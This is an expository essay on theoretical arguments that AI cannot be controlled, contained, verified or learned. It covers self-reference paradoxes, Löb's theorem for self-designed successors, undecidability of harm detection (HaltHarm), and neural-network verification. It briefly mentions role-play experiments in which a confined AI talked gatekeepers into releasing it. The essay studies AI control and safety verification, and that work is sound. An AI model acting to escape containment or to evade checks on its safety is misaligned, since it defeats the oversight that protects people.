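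These people have an advantage because they make an extra assumption, not because they reason better. A could also prove that if A is accurate, then G is well-behaved. If a program consulted one of these people instead of A and did the opposite of what that person predicted, the person would be in A's position. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior overall.

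The theorem also applies to questions about finite time. Suppose a program stops if A answers "does not stop within *T* steps" about it, and otherwise loops forever. If A gave that answer quickly, the program would stop within *T* steps and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly *T* steps, even though a short proof shows that the program does not stop in that time. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding routes through a network, and checking for harmful behaviour. For the last, they use a program that does harm only if A has declared it harmless.

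Letting A be uncertain does not necessarily help. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system calibrated if, whenever it answers "stops" with some probability *p* above zero, the program's actual probability of stopping is within 0.25 of *p*. They construct a program that runs A on the program's own code many times to estimate whether A answers "stops" more than half the time. The program loops forever if it estimates that A does, and otherwise stops. The estimate is right with probability at least 99%.

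If A answers "stops" 70% of the time, calibration requires the program to stop with a probability of at least 45%, but it stops with a probability of at most 1%. If A gives that answer 30% of the time, the program should stop with a probability of at most 55%, but it stops with a probability of at least 99%. If A gives it exactly 50% of the time, the program usually never finishes its estimate, so it stops too rarely. The only remaining possibility is that A never answers "stops", although the program almost always stops.

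This definition is stricter than the ordinary one. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain, whereas A has to be approximately right about every program. A system that was calibrated only on average could be badly wrong about this program, and the theorem would not apply to that system.

Relaxing the accuracy requirement in a similar way also avoids the original theorem. If A is right about all but one program in a million, it still cannot correctly call G well-behaved, but people can no longer prove that G is well-behaved by assuming that A never errs. If nobody trusts A, it may be both accurate and a human-level reasoner, but people who need to rely on it cannot assume that it is accurate. Finally, if a human-level reasoner may fail on a few contrived cases, A can decline to judge programs that refer to A and match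 people on everything else.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is worst-case, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve very many interesting problems. Developers could train a new version of A to solve G, but that version would have its own counterpart to G. Panigrahy and Sharan also suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might encounter problems that refer to the systems themselves in practice.

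The theorem applies to both trained and hand-written systems, if they are programs. But a language model that sometimes makes false claims is not accurate in the required sense, so the theorem does not limit it. The theorem would apply to a model that could answer only after a reliable proof checker had approved the answer.

### The order to disobey

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) presents an argument against control based on the order "Disobey!", which a machine breaks whether it obeys or disobeys. He distinguishes this from an order to draw a four-sided triangle, which nobody can carry out but which doesn't tell the machine to disobey.

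The paradox affects only one of Yampolskiy's four types of control. He illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder of the road |
| Aligned | Drives to a rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a restroom |
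| Delegated | Stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because a workout would do the passenger good |

Only explicit control requires the machine to take "Disobey!" literally. Under implicit control, it could use common sense and ask what the person meant, much as an accurate checker can answer "don't know" about G.

Yampolskiy nevertheless claims to show that none of the four types can guarantee both safety and control. His case against delegated control does not depend on self-reference. He argues that a machine serving the wishes people would have if they were wiser would be serving people very different from those alive today, so people alive today would be neither safe nor in control. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes that guarantee neither safety nor control. A reader of von Wendt and Ellen's summary on the online forum LessWrong objected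 that this gives no reason to think that nothing between the extremes could work. The objection is good, and Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves say that the status of implicit, aligned and delegated control needs more research.

The paradox depends on the order given to the machine, not on how the machine was built or trained. For the same reason, it also applies to people and to self-control. Brcic and Yampolskiy therefore conclude that researchers need a better definition of control, one that at least settles whether an agent can control itself.

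### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Self-reference creates a more specific difficulty for a machine that designs its own replacement. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove the statement "If this system proves X, then X is true" only if it can prove X itself. When X is a contradiction, the statement amounts to a claim that the system is consistent, so Gödel's second theorem is a special case. Replacing "I do not believe G" with "If I believe G, then X" adapts Chalmers's derivation to prove the general theorem.

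In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for a machine that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. Suppose that the machine wants to build a faster successor that uses the same formal system and follows the same rule. It can reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. If the system proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
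3. Everything the successor does will therefore be safe.

By Löb's theorem, the machine can establish step 2 only for actions it can already prove safe. It therefore cannot approve the successor's future decisions in general, and checking each one beforehand would defeat the purpose of building a more capable machine. It could approve a successor that used a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can often prove a weaker one sound. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own replacement, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

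Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a partial reply. It is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where no trader using a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, the procedure comes to rely on its future probabilities. Roughly, if its calculations show that it will later give a statement a probability of 90%, it gives the statement about 90% now. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because a high probability is not a proof. But the results hold only in the limit, the procedure is far too slow for practical use, and relying on future probabilities for mathematical statements does not show that a successor will act safely.

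Löb's theorem is an obstacle for any machine, programmed or trained, that requires a formal proof about its successor. A trained system that judges its successor by testing avoids this obstacle but gets no guarantee. The theorem also does not prevent people from using a stronger formal system to prove something about a machine and its successor.

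## Arguments that no test can tell whether a system is safe

Before releasing an AI system, a developer would like to test whether it is safe. Two theorems about computer programs rule out a test that gives the correct answer for every program.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run forever. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. A yes-or-no problem with this property is called undecidable. The usual proof is a diagonal construction. Running a program will eventually show that it stops, if it does, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

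Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable. Behaviour means which output the program gives for each input, not how its code is written, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program squares numbers. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, someone could write a new program that takes a number, runs T on I, ignores the result, and then returns the square of the number. The new program squares numbers if T stops on I, and otherwise never returns anything. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

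### A program that does harm if another program stops

The best-known application to AI is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. Suppose that a harm detector could correctly report, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. The proof that no such detector exists has four steps:

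1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and then runs a short routine that harms people.
3. If T stops on I, HaltHarm reaches the routine and does harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never does any harm.
4. Ask the detector about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops on I, so the detector would solve the halting problem.

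The proof works for any definition of harm, provided that the routine in step 2 is harmful and running T in isolation is not.

This theorem covers programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful operation available. They conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

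Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. A controller that allowed only programs it had proved harmless would keep people safe, but it would fail the second condition because it would also block some harmless programs that it could not prove harmless. In the abstract of the published version, they say more precisely that "total containment" is impossible. They also hold that a detector must simulate the program it is judging, but a detector can reason about code without running it, just as a programmer can see that a program with a single print statement will stop.

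Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to finding busy beavers to show how hard it would be. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols of any machine that has the same number of states and eventually stops. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote this, nobody knew whether the five-state record holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it was, by determining which five-state machines stop. The example now also shows that people can sometimes answer many particular cases of an undecidable question.

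Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without proof that launching an app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that people can likewise assume a superintelligence is safe in practice, especially if it changes as it learns.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge accepted the theorem but disputed what follows from it. It argued that developers need to assess particular programs, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Researchers have also used formal verification, which checks software by mathematical proof,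 to prove that an operating system correctly implements its specification.

Strictly speaking, the question of whether one particular program is safe cannot be undecidable. It has one right answer, so either a procedure that always outputs "safe" or one that always outputs "unsafe" is correct, but it can be hard to find out which. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and do harm if it found one. Nobody could certify that program as safe without settling the conjecture. CSER notes that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle.

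Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply, which is why they assume that a superintelligence can run arbitrary programs. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. Even a system that surpassed people at every task they routinely face would not need to run them, because those tasks are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for the calculations they do.

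This shows that the theorem allows a safe design. Developers may still not choose one, because a system that can write and run its own code is more useful than one that cannot. CSER does not claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict, and it considers the unintended consequences of complex programs a potentially great source of risk.

### Traits that depend on how a machine works

Fox objects to the use of Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also invoke to argue that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. The theorem covers only what Fox calls semantic traits, which depend entirely on the outputs a machine gives for each input. Having exactly 50 internal states, for example, is not a semantic trait, and anyone can check it by counting.

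A trait that requires a machine to answer within a time limit is not semantic either, because a programmer can always add pointless loops that slow a machine down without changing its answers. Fox suspects that intelligence involves such a limit, since few people would call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. Moral behaviour may involve one too, because a self-driving bus might have less than a second to choose between two collisions. Containment can also depend on a machine's inner workings. A machine that writes a secret into its memory and erases it before answering could leak the secret to anyone who can read the memory.

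Rice's theorem therefore does not settle whether these traits are decidable. Fox does not prove them decidable, and shows that some traits that depend on inner workings are undecidable, such as both having a given number of states and stopping on every input.

The objection is weaker against HaltHarm, because that proof starts from the halting problem rather than Rice's theorem. A version of HaltHarm that ended by revealing a secret would probably also defeat a general test for Fox's kind of containment, as long as it could run T without writing down anything secret. A time limit helps with a single input, since a checker can run the program in isolation until the limit, though the check may take about as long as the program itself.

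Fox still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of five role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded the human gatekeeper to let him out in three of them. The experiments are evidence that human gatekeepers are fallible, but they have no bearing on whether a procedure can decide containment.

### Building systems from verified parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues agree that no procedure can check every AI, and propose building only systems that are proved aligned from the start. They assume that someone has written a judge function, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A system is aligned if the judge would approve its output for every possible input. A developer can build an unlimited number of aligned systems from a finite set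 of provably aligned components and operations that provably preserve alignment. Many other systems would also be aligned, but without a proof.

Their simplest design is a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with a stock output the judge accepts. This works for any model, trained or hand-written, that always stops, because the judge would have nothing to examine if the model ran forever. Melo and colleagues therefore want every AI system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps. They stress that this requirement makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned.

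The filter leaves most of the difficulty to whoever writes the judge function. It also requires an acceptable stock output for every input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a fast-moving car may have no action that is always safe.

### A restatement for systems that modify themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* replies to Melo and colleagues. It concedes that an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that a guarantee for an AGI that rewrites itself would have to cover whatever it might become. The paper uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements true in every finite structure, and concludes that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

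Melo and colleagues do not need such a procedure. If the system can modify itself only through operations that provably preserve alignment, every later version will be aligned. The paper itself accepts that its theorem on self-modification need not apply to a system with a small, fixed set of permitted changes, although such a system gives up some capacity to improve itself. This is close to CSER's suggestion, which the paper does not discuss. The restriction has a further drawback if the system must prove for itself that its successors are safe, because Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about a successor that uses the same formal system.

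The theorem on self-modification takes a fixed rule for changing programs and a definition of "safe". Under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will keep the same status, safe or unsafe, after the change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. The paper then concludes that even if a program is known to be safe now, no procedure can tell whether it will be safe after its next change.

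That conclusion does not follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the change makes it run forever on every input except 0. No program is safe after this change, so a program that is safe now will predictably become unsafe, although whether it was safe before the change is undecidable. The conclusion holds for some other kinds of change. For example, suppose a program stops answering larger inputs once it has given the answer 1. No general procedure can tell whether a program that is safe now will ever give that answer.

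*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* does not answer Fox's objection either. It assumes that safety depends only on what a system does, which Fox disputes. It also argues that a second AGI would not help as a supervisor, because it would be equally hard to verify. But a simple program can check a proof written by a much more capable system. The paper discusses this approach, known as proof-carrying code, and objects that the AGI could not take safe actions whose proofs were too complex for the checker.

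Finally, the paper argues that any checker can inspect only finitely many cases, so an unsafe system could behave well in those cases and badly elsewhere. This is true of tests that run a system on chosen inputs, but a checker that reasons about the system's code or weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

### Verifying a small network

A trained network is a program, but a feed-forward network, in which data pass once through a fixed series of layers, is a very restricted one. It performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops. Melo and colleagues point out that a checker could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs, where L is the length of each input in bits. For a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 8 bits for each colour value, L is 24,576.

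Verifiers avoid this by checking whole ranges of inputs at once. Many networks consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once a verifier has fixed which units are active, the network's output is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find its largest value.

A network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. Unit A receives *x*₁ − *x*₂, unit B receives *x*₂ − *x*₁, and the network's output is the sum of the two units' outputs. When each input is exactly 0 or 1, the network computes exclusive-or. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any inputs from 0 to 1.

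A quick method looks at each unit separately. Neither unit can output more than 1, so the total is at most 2. This is correct but not good enough, because it ignores the fact that A and B cannot both be active. The exact method goes through every combination:

| Unit A | Unit B | When this happens | Network's output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Never | None | None |
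| Active | Inactive | *x*₁ > *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | *x*₂ > *x*₁ | *x*₂ − *x*₁ | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | *x*₁ = *x*₂ | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many pairs of inputs. If the claim had been that the output never exceeds 0.9, the second row would have given a counterexample, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.

With *n* units, there are up to 2*ⁿ* combinations. According to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

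ReLU networks are hard to verify because they can encode logic puzzles. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems that each turn a logical formula, whose variables can be true or false, into a network with one hidden layer. When every input is 0 or 1, one output can reach 1 only if the formula can be true. A second output is used to rule out other inputs. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast at deciding whether any such formula can be true, and no known method is fast on all of them.

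This is a worst-case result, and verifiers often do much better. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, introduced a method that postpones splitting the problem into cases. It first ignores the ReLU conditions and solves the linear part of the problem. The limits it finds often show whether a unit is active or inactive, so the verifier doesn't need to consider both. In the small example, splitting on unit A alone is enough, because the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ also determines whether B is active. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that Reluplex can still need exponentially many cases in the worst case.

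Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Checking every combination of active and inactive units in one network would mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, but Reluplex verified various properties without doing so. Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished.

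### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

The 2025 competition included networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings gets the right label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions for given ranges of five measurements |
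| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays right if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays right after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. Like the quick method above, it calculates limits layer by layer, and it splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose.

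The vision transformers are small versions of the networks behind large language models. Their designers limited them to two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify, and the transformers label only about 60% of images correctly. Large language models have billions of parameters, more than ten thousand times as many. But the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is far larger than the vision transformers, yet some of its verification problems involve changing a single pixel.

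Verifiers can also make mistakes. Under the competition's stricter standard, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 wrong or unsupported results. Of these, 55 came from a tool that relies on sampling inputs and so cannot prove that a property holds. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded numbers differently. A proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the same network on real hardware.

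Language models raise another problem because their inputs vary in length. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each position in the text draws information from only one other position at a time. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. This proves that no fast method works in every case, which is only assumed for NP-complete problems.

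The proof relies on transformers that work as counters. A transformer whose size grows only polynomially with *N* can count to 2 to the power of 2*ᴺ*, so the shortest input it accepts may be extremely long. A verifier looking for an input that triggers unsafe behaviour could also have to search inputs that long. These results hold when the transformer stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real hardware does. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Sälzer and colleagues that verification becomes undecidable for some transformers if the number of digits is unlimited.

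Both results allow inputs of any length. A model with a maximum input length is a finite function, so its precisely defined properties are decidable, though deciding them may take more computation than is feasible. Training may also never produce the giant counters that make the worst case hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode them.

For now, they say, verification tools largely can't handle transformers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise finds only a few works on verifying them, and the two it names are about robustness to small changes in the input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts a circuit, a small part of the network that performs one task, and verifies that instead of the whole language model. It checks whether the circuit makes the same decisions as a simple reference program over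 a stated range of inputs.

### Loops, memory and tools

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of its next input. Nothing guarantees that it will produce the token that marks the end of the text, so developers set a maximum length. Without this limit, the model might be able to carry out any computation. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a proof by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with softmax attention, the standard kind, are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

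A limit on each text does not limit an agent that calls the model repeatedly. Melo and colleagues point out that such a loop can bring undecidability back even if every call ends. The loop also weakens their filter, because a judge that examines outputs one at a time may miss harm that several outputs cause together. If the agent can run code, a user could give it HaltHarm to run.

Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Any real computer also has limited memory. With *M* bits it has at most 2*ᴹ* states, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but a full check would require a much larger computer. An agent with internet access may also be able to use other machines' memory.

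Some systems with loops can still be verified over an unlimited period of operation. One set of problems in the 2025 competition concerns networks that help keep simple controlled systems safe. The verifier tries to prove that, from any state in a designated safe set, the next step leads to another state in the set. If the proof succeeds, a system that starts in the set will stay safe forever, even though the verifier has examined only one step. The systems have two to six state variables, and the proof requires an exact model of how they respond to the controller. Nobody has a comparable model of everything an AI agent might affect.

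### Stating "harm" as a property

A verifier needs a precise property to check. Such properties can be written for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because its inputs are five numbers and its output is one of five pieces of advice. But a proof that its advice follows certain rules does not show that the rules prevent collisions.

"Harm" is much harder to define. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it is harmful to insult people, lie to them or trespass on their property, and how likely a harm has to be before it counts. Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on circumstances the system has no information about. For example, the same instructions for handling a chemical may protect one reader and help another hurt someone.

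This vagueness does not weaken the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, which needs only one clearly harmful routine. But proving a system harmless requires a definition that covers every case. Melo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the judge function already exists.

The competition's sentence classifiers are an example of researchers replacing a vague concept with a checkable one. One of them deals with medical questions, and its designers were concerned about chatbots that give harmful advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For every sentence in one of the two classes, the designers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. But the box may leave out rewordings the designers did not think of, and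 it may contain sentences with a different meaning. The proof also does not establish whether the advice a chatbot goes on to give is harmful.

Leben's question about likelihood is difficult even with a good definition of harm. Almost any action could lead to harm, so a rule against all possible harm would forbid almost everything a machine could do. A more permissive rule has to specify how much risk is acceptable, and mathematics cannot supply that number.

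## The argument that learning human-level cognition would take too long

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that producing a human-like AI by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data, and they offer a proof. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, who denied that a computer could reproduce human thought, they accept that thought may be a form of computation.

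### Hard problems and reductions

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, the size of the input, and intractable if no method does. If *n* is 100, a method that needs *n*³ steps takes a million, while one that needs 2*ⁿ* takes about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the first finishes in a millisecond and the second in about 40 trillion years.

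P is the class of yes-or-no problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A completed sudoku is easy to check, but solving one may take a lot of trial and error. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), if P and NP were the same class, some method would quickly solve enormous sudokus and break the best encryption. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

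Computer scientists usually prove that a new problem is hard by a reduction, which shows that a fast method for the new problem would also quickly solve one already known to be hard. The proof of Rice's theorem uses a reduction to show that a procedure that recognised squaring programs would solve the halting problem. In a proof of intractability, the translation from the old problem to the new one must also be fast, and it must produce genuine instances of the new problem, because a method for the new problem might not work on anything else.

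### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. The engineer has two things:

- a source of examples, D, each of which pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones;
- a limit, *K*, on the length of the program.

The task is to find a program of length at most *K* whose algorithm A satisfies

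Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*|/|B| + ε(*n*).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B*ₛ* is the set of human-like behaviours in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, so A has to beat random choice by a margin of ε(*n*). The engineer needs to succeed only with probability δ(*n*). Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) may be small, as long as they are at least 1/*nᵈ* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. If *d* is 2 and *n* is 1,000, each can be as low as one in a million.

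The engineer also has error-free data, a guarantee that a suitable program exists, and the freedom to use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that building human-like AI from real data is at least as hard as solving this problem.

### From Perfect-vs-Chance to human-like AI

The known hard problem in their proof is Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a size limit *k* and a source of examples, each pairing a string of *n* digits with a single 0 or 1. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. In the "perfect" case, some efficient program of size at most *k* always predicts the single digit correctly. In the "chance" case, no program within that limit, however slow, is right noticeably more than half the time. The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance follows from a theorem by Hirahara in *NP-Hardness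 of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022).

Suppose that a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning. It could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations, the single digits as behaviours and *k* as the limit *K*, and run M.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program is right clearly more than half the time, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

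In the perfect case, each run has some chance of producing a program that beats guessing, so enough runs will almost certainly produce one. In the chance case, no such program exists. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and almost always correctly. If no fast method, even one that uses randomness, can solve NP-hard problems, then M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI made in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys" that look human-like only in undemanding tests. In their view, these systems fail even the theorem's low standard and are wrong in exponentially many situations.

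A system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly always. There are 2*ⁿ* situations of length *n*, so a system that errs in 1% of them errs in exponentially many. Existing systems also appear to beat chance easily. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so a chatbot that replied sensibly one time in a hundred would be far above chance. The formal standard concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, so no finite test can refute the theorem. The theorem also does not show that today's systems fail in the situations people put them in.

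### Two meanings of D

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a more basic problem, which is that D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour in different situations. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and their appendix requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution".

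The reduction needs the broader meaning. It gives the method M examples from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, which may look nothing like human behaviour. A method that learned only from human behaviour might fail on them, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's theorem. With the broader meaning the proof can work, but AI-by-Learning is then the general problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method is likely to solve this problem.

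The theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but the conclusion about AI requires every fast method to fail on one particular distribution, that of human behaviour. Hirahara and Nanashima's *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* describes the standard model in learning theory as requiring a learner to cope with every function in a class and every distribution of examples. An engineer needs a method that copes only with the distribution of human behaviour.

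Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that machines can learn. The proof does not depend on the examples being about people, so "AGI" could be replaced throughout with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify those images is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. They might conceivably have succeeded at an intractable task, so Guerzhoy adds a task that is clearly tractable, which is to sort images by whether their average brightness is below or above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner can average the pixels in each example and look for the cutoff that separates the two groups.

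### Hard and easy cases of the same problem

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to a hard class. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of its terms to hold. SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and in NP, but the version in which no clause has more than two terms, called 2-SAT, is easy.

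A clause such as "*x* or *y*" means that if *x* is false, *y* must be true. A solver can therefore turn a 2-SAT formula into a list of implications and follow them. The formula is impossible to satisfy exactly when, for some variable, assuming it true forces it to be false and assuming it false forces it to be true. Consider these four clauses:

- *x* or *y*
- *x* or not *y*
- not *x* or *y*
- not *x* or not *y*

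If *x* is true, the third clause requires *y* to be true, and the fourth then requires *x* to be false. If *x* is false, the first clause requires *y* to be true, and the second then requires *x* to be true. No choice of values works, and the solver finds this without trying every combination. When a clause has three terms, ruling out one still leaves a choice between the other two, so the solver may have to explore a rapidly growing number of branches.

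Even without such a simple restriction, SAT solvers often do well. Guerzhoy, in *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive*, notes that they work on some distributions of inputs but not others, and that nobody has a formal theory of what makes a solver good. Knowing that a problem is NP-hard therefore tells us little about how a program will perform on the cases it is given. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) even argues that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the practical benefits people would expect if P equalled NP.

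The hard cases in Hirahara's theorem are also unlike the problem of training a large model. In the perfect case, the program picks out certain digits of the string and reports whether the number of ones among them is odd. Hirahara notes that a standard method for solving simultaneous equations easily finds a rule of this kind that fits the examples. The hard part is deciding whether a very short program can express the rule. Listing which of the *n* digits to count takes *n* bits, so these cases are hard only if the program must be shorter than about *n* bits, the length of one situation's description. Today's language models are far larger than any single input they accept. Van Rooij and colleagues let their engineer buy more memory, and in these cases a modest amount would remove the difficulty.

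Researchers can prove that learning is hard without such a tight limit, but they then rely on assumptions from cryptography. In Guerzhoy's example of an unlearnable distribution, the behaviours come from a cryptographic hash function, whose input nobody can feasibly work out from its output. A computer can generate examples with little computation, but a learner that sees only inputs and outputs finds no usable pattern. Sorting bright images from dark ones also means learning a function from examples, but similar images usually get the same answer. Nobody has shown that learning human behaviour is more like learning the hash function than like sorting the images.

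This also undermines the claim that the result is a lower bound. Van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's task easier by assuming perfect data and a low standard of success, but they may have made it much harder by requiring the method to work on every distribution.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, which leaves open whether it is learnable. A repaired proof would first need a mathematical description of human behaviour. Requiring only that a computer can draw examples from a distribution efficiently excludes very little. It even allows distributions made up mostly of ungrammatical strings that people would hardly ever produce. Real behaviour is highly structured. For instance, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

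Someone might reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include some unlearnable functions. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. Learning may become much easier if the data include their written working, and without it the problem may be hard but uninteresting. For example, no learner can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but this is little evidence of whether it could learn to reason or hold a conversation. A repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters.

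The proof would also have to consider the learner's inductive bias, which is the kind of solution it is built to favour. Convolutional networks, which look for the same local patterns all over an image, are believed to learn easily from photographs because their design suits such images. A blind search through all possible programs might be hopeless on a problem that a well-designed learner can solve. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find suitable biases for AGI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

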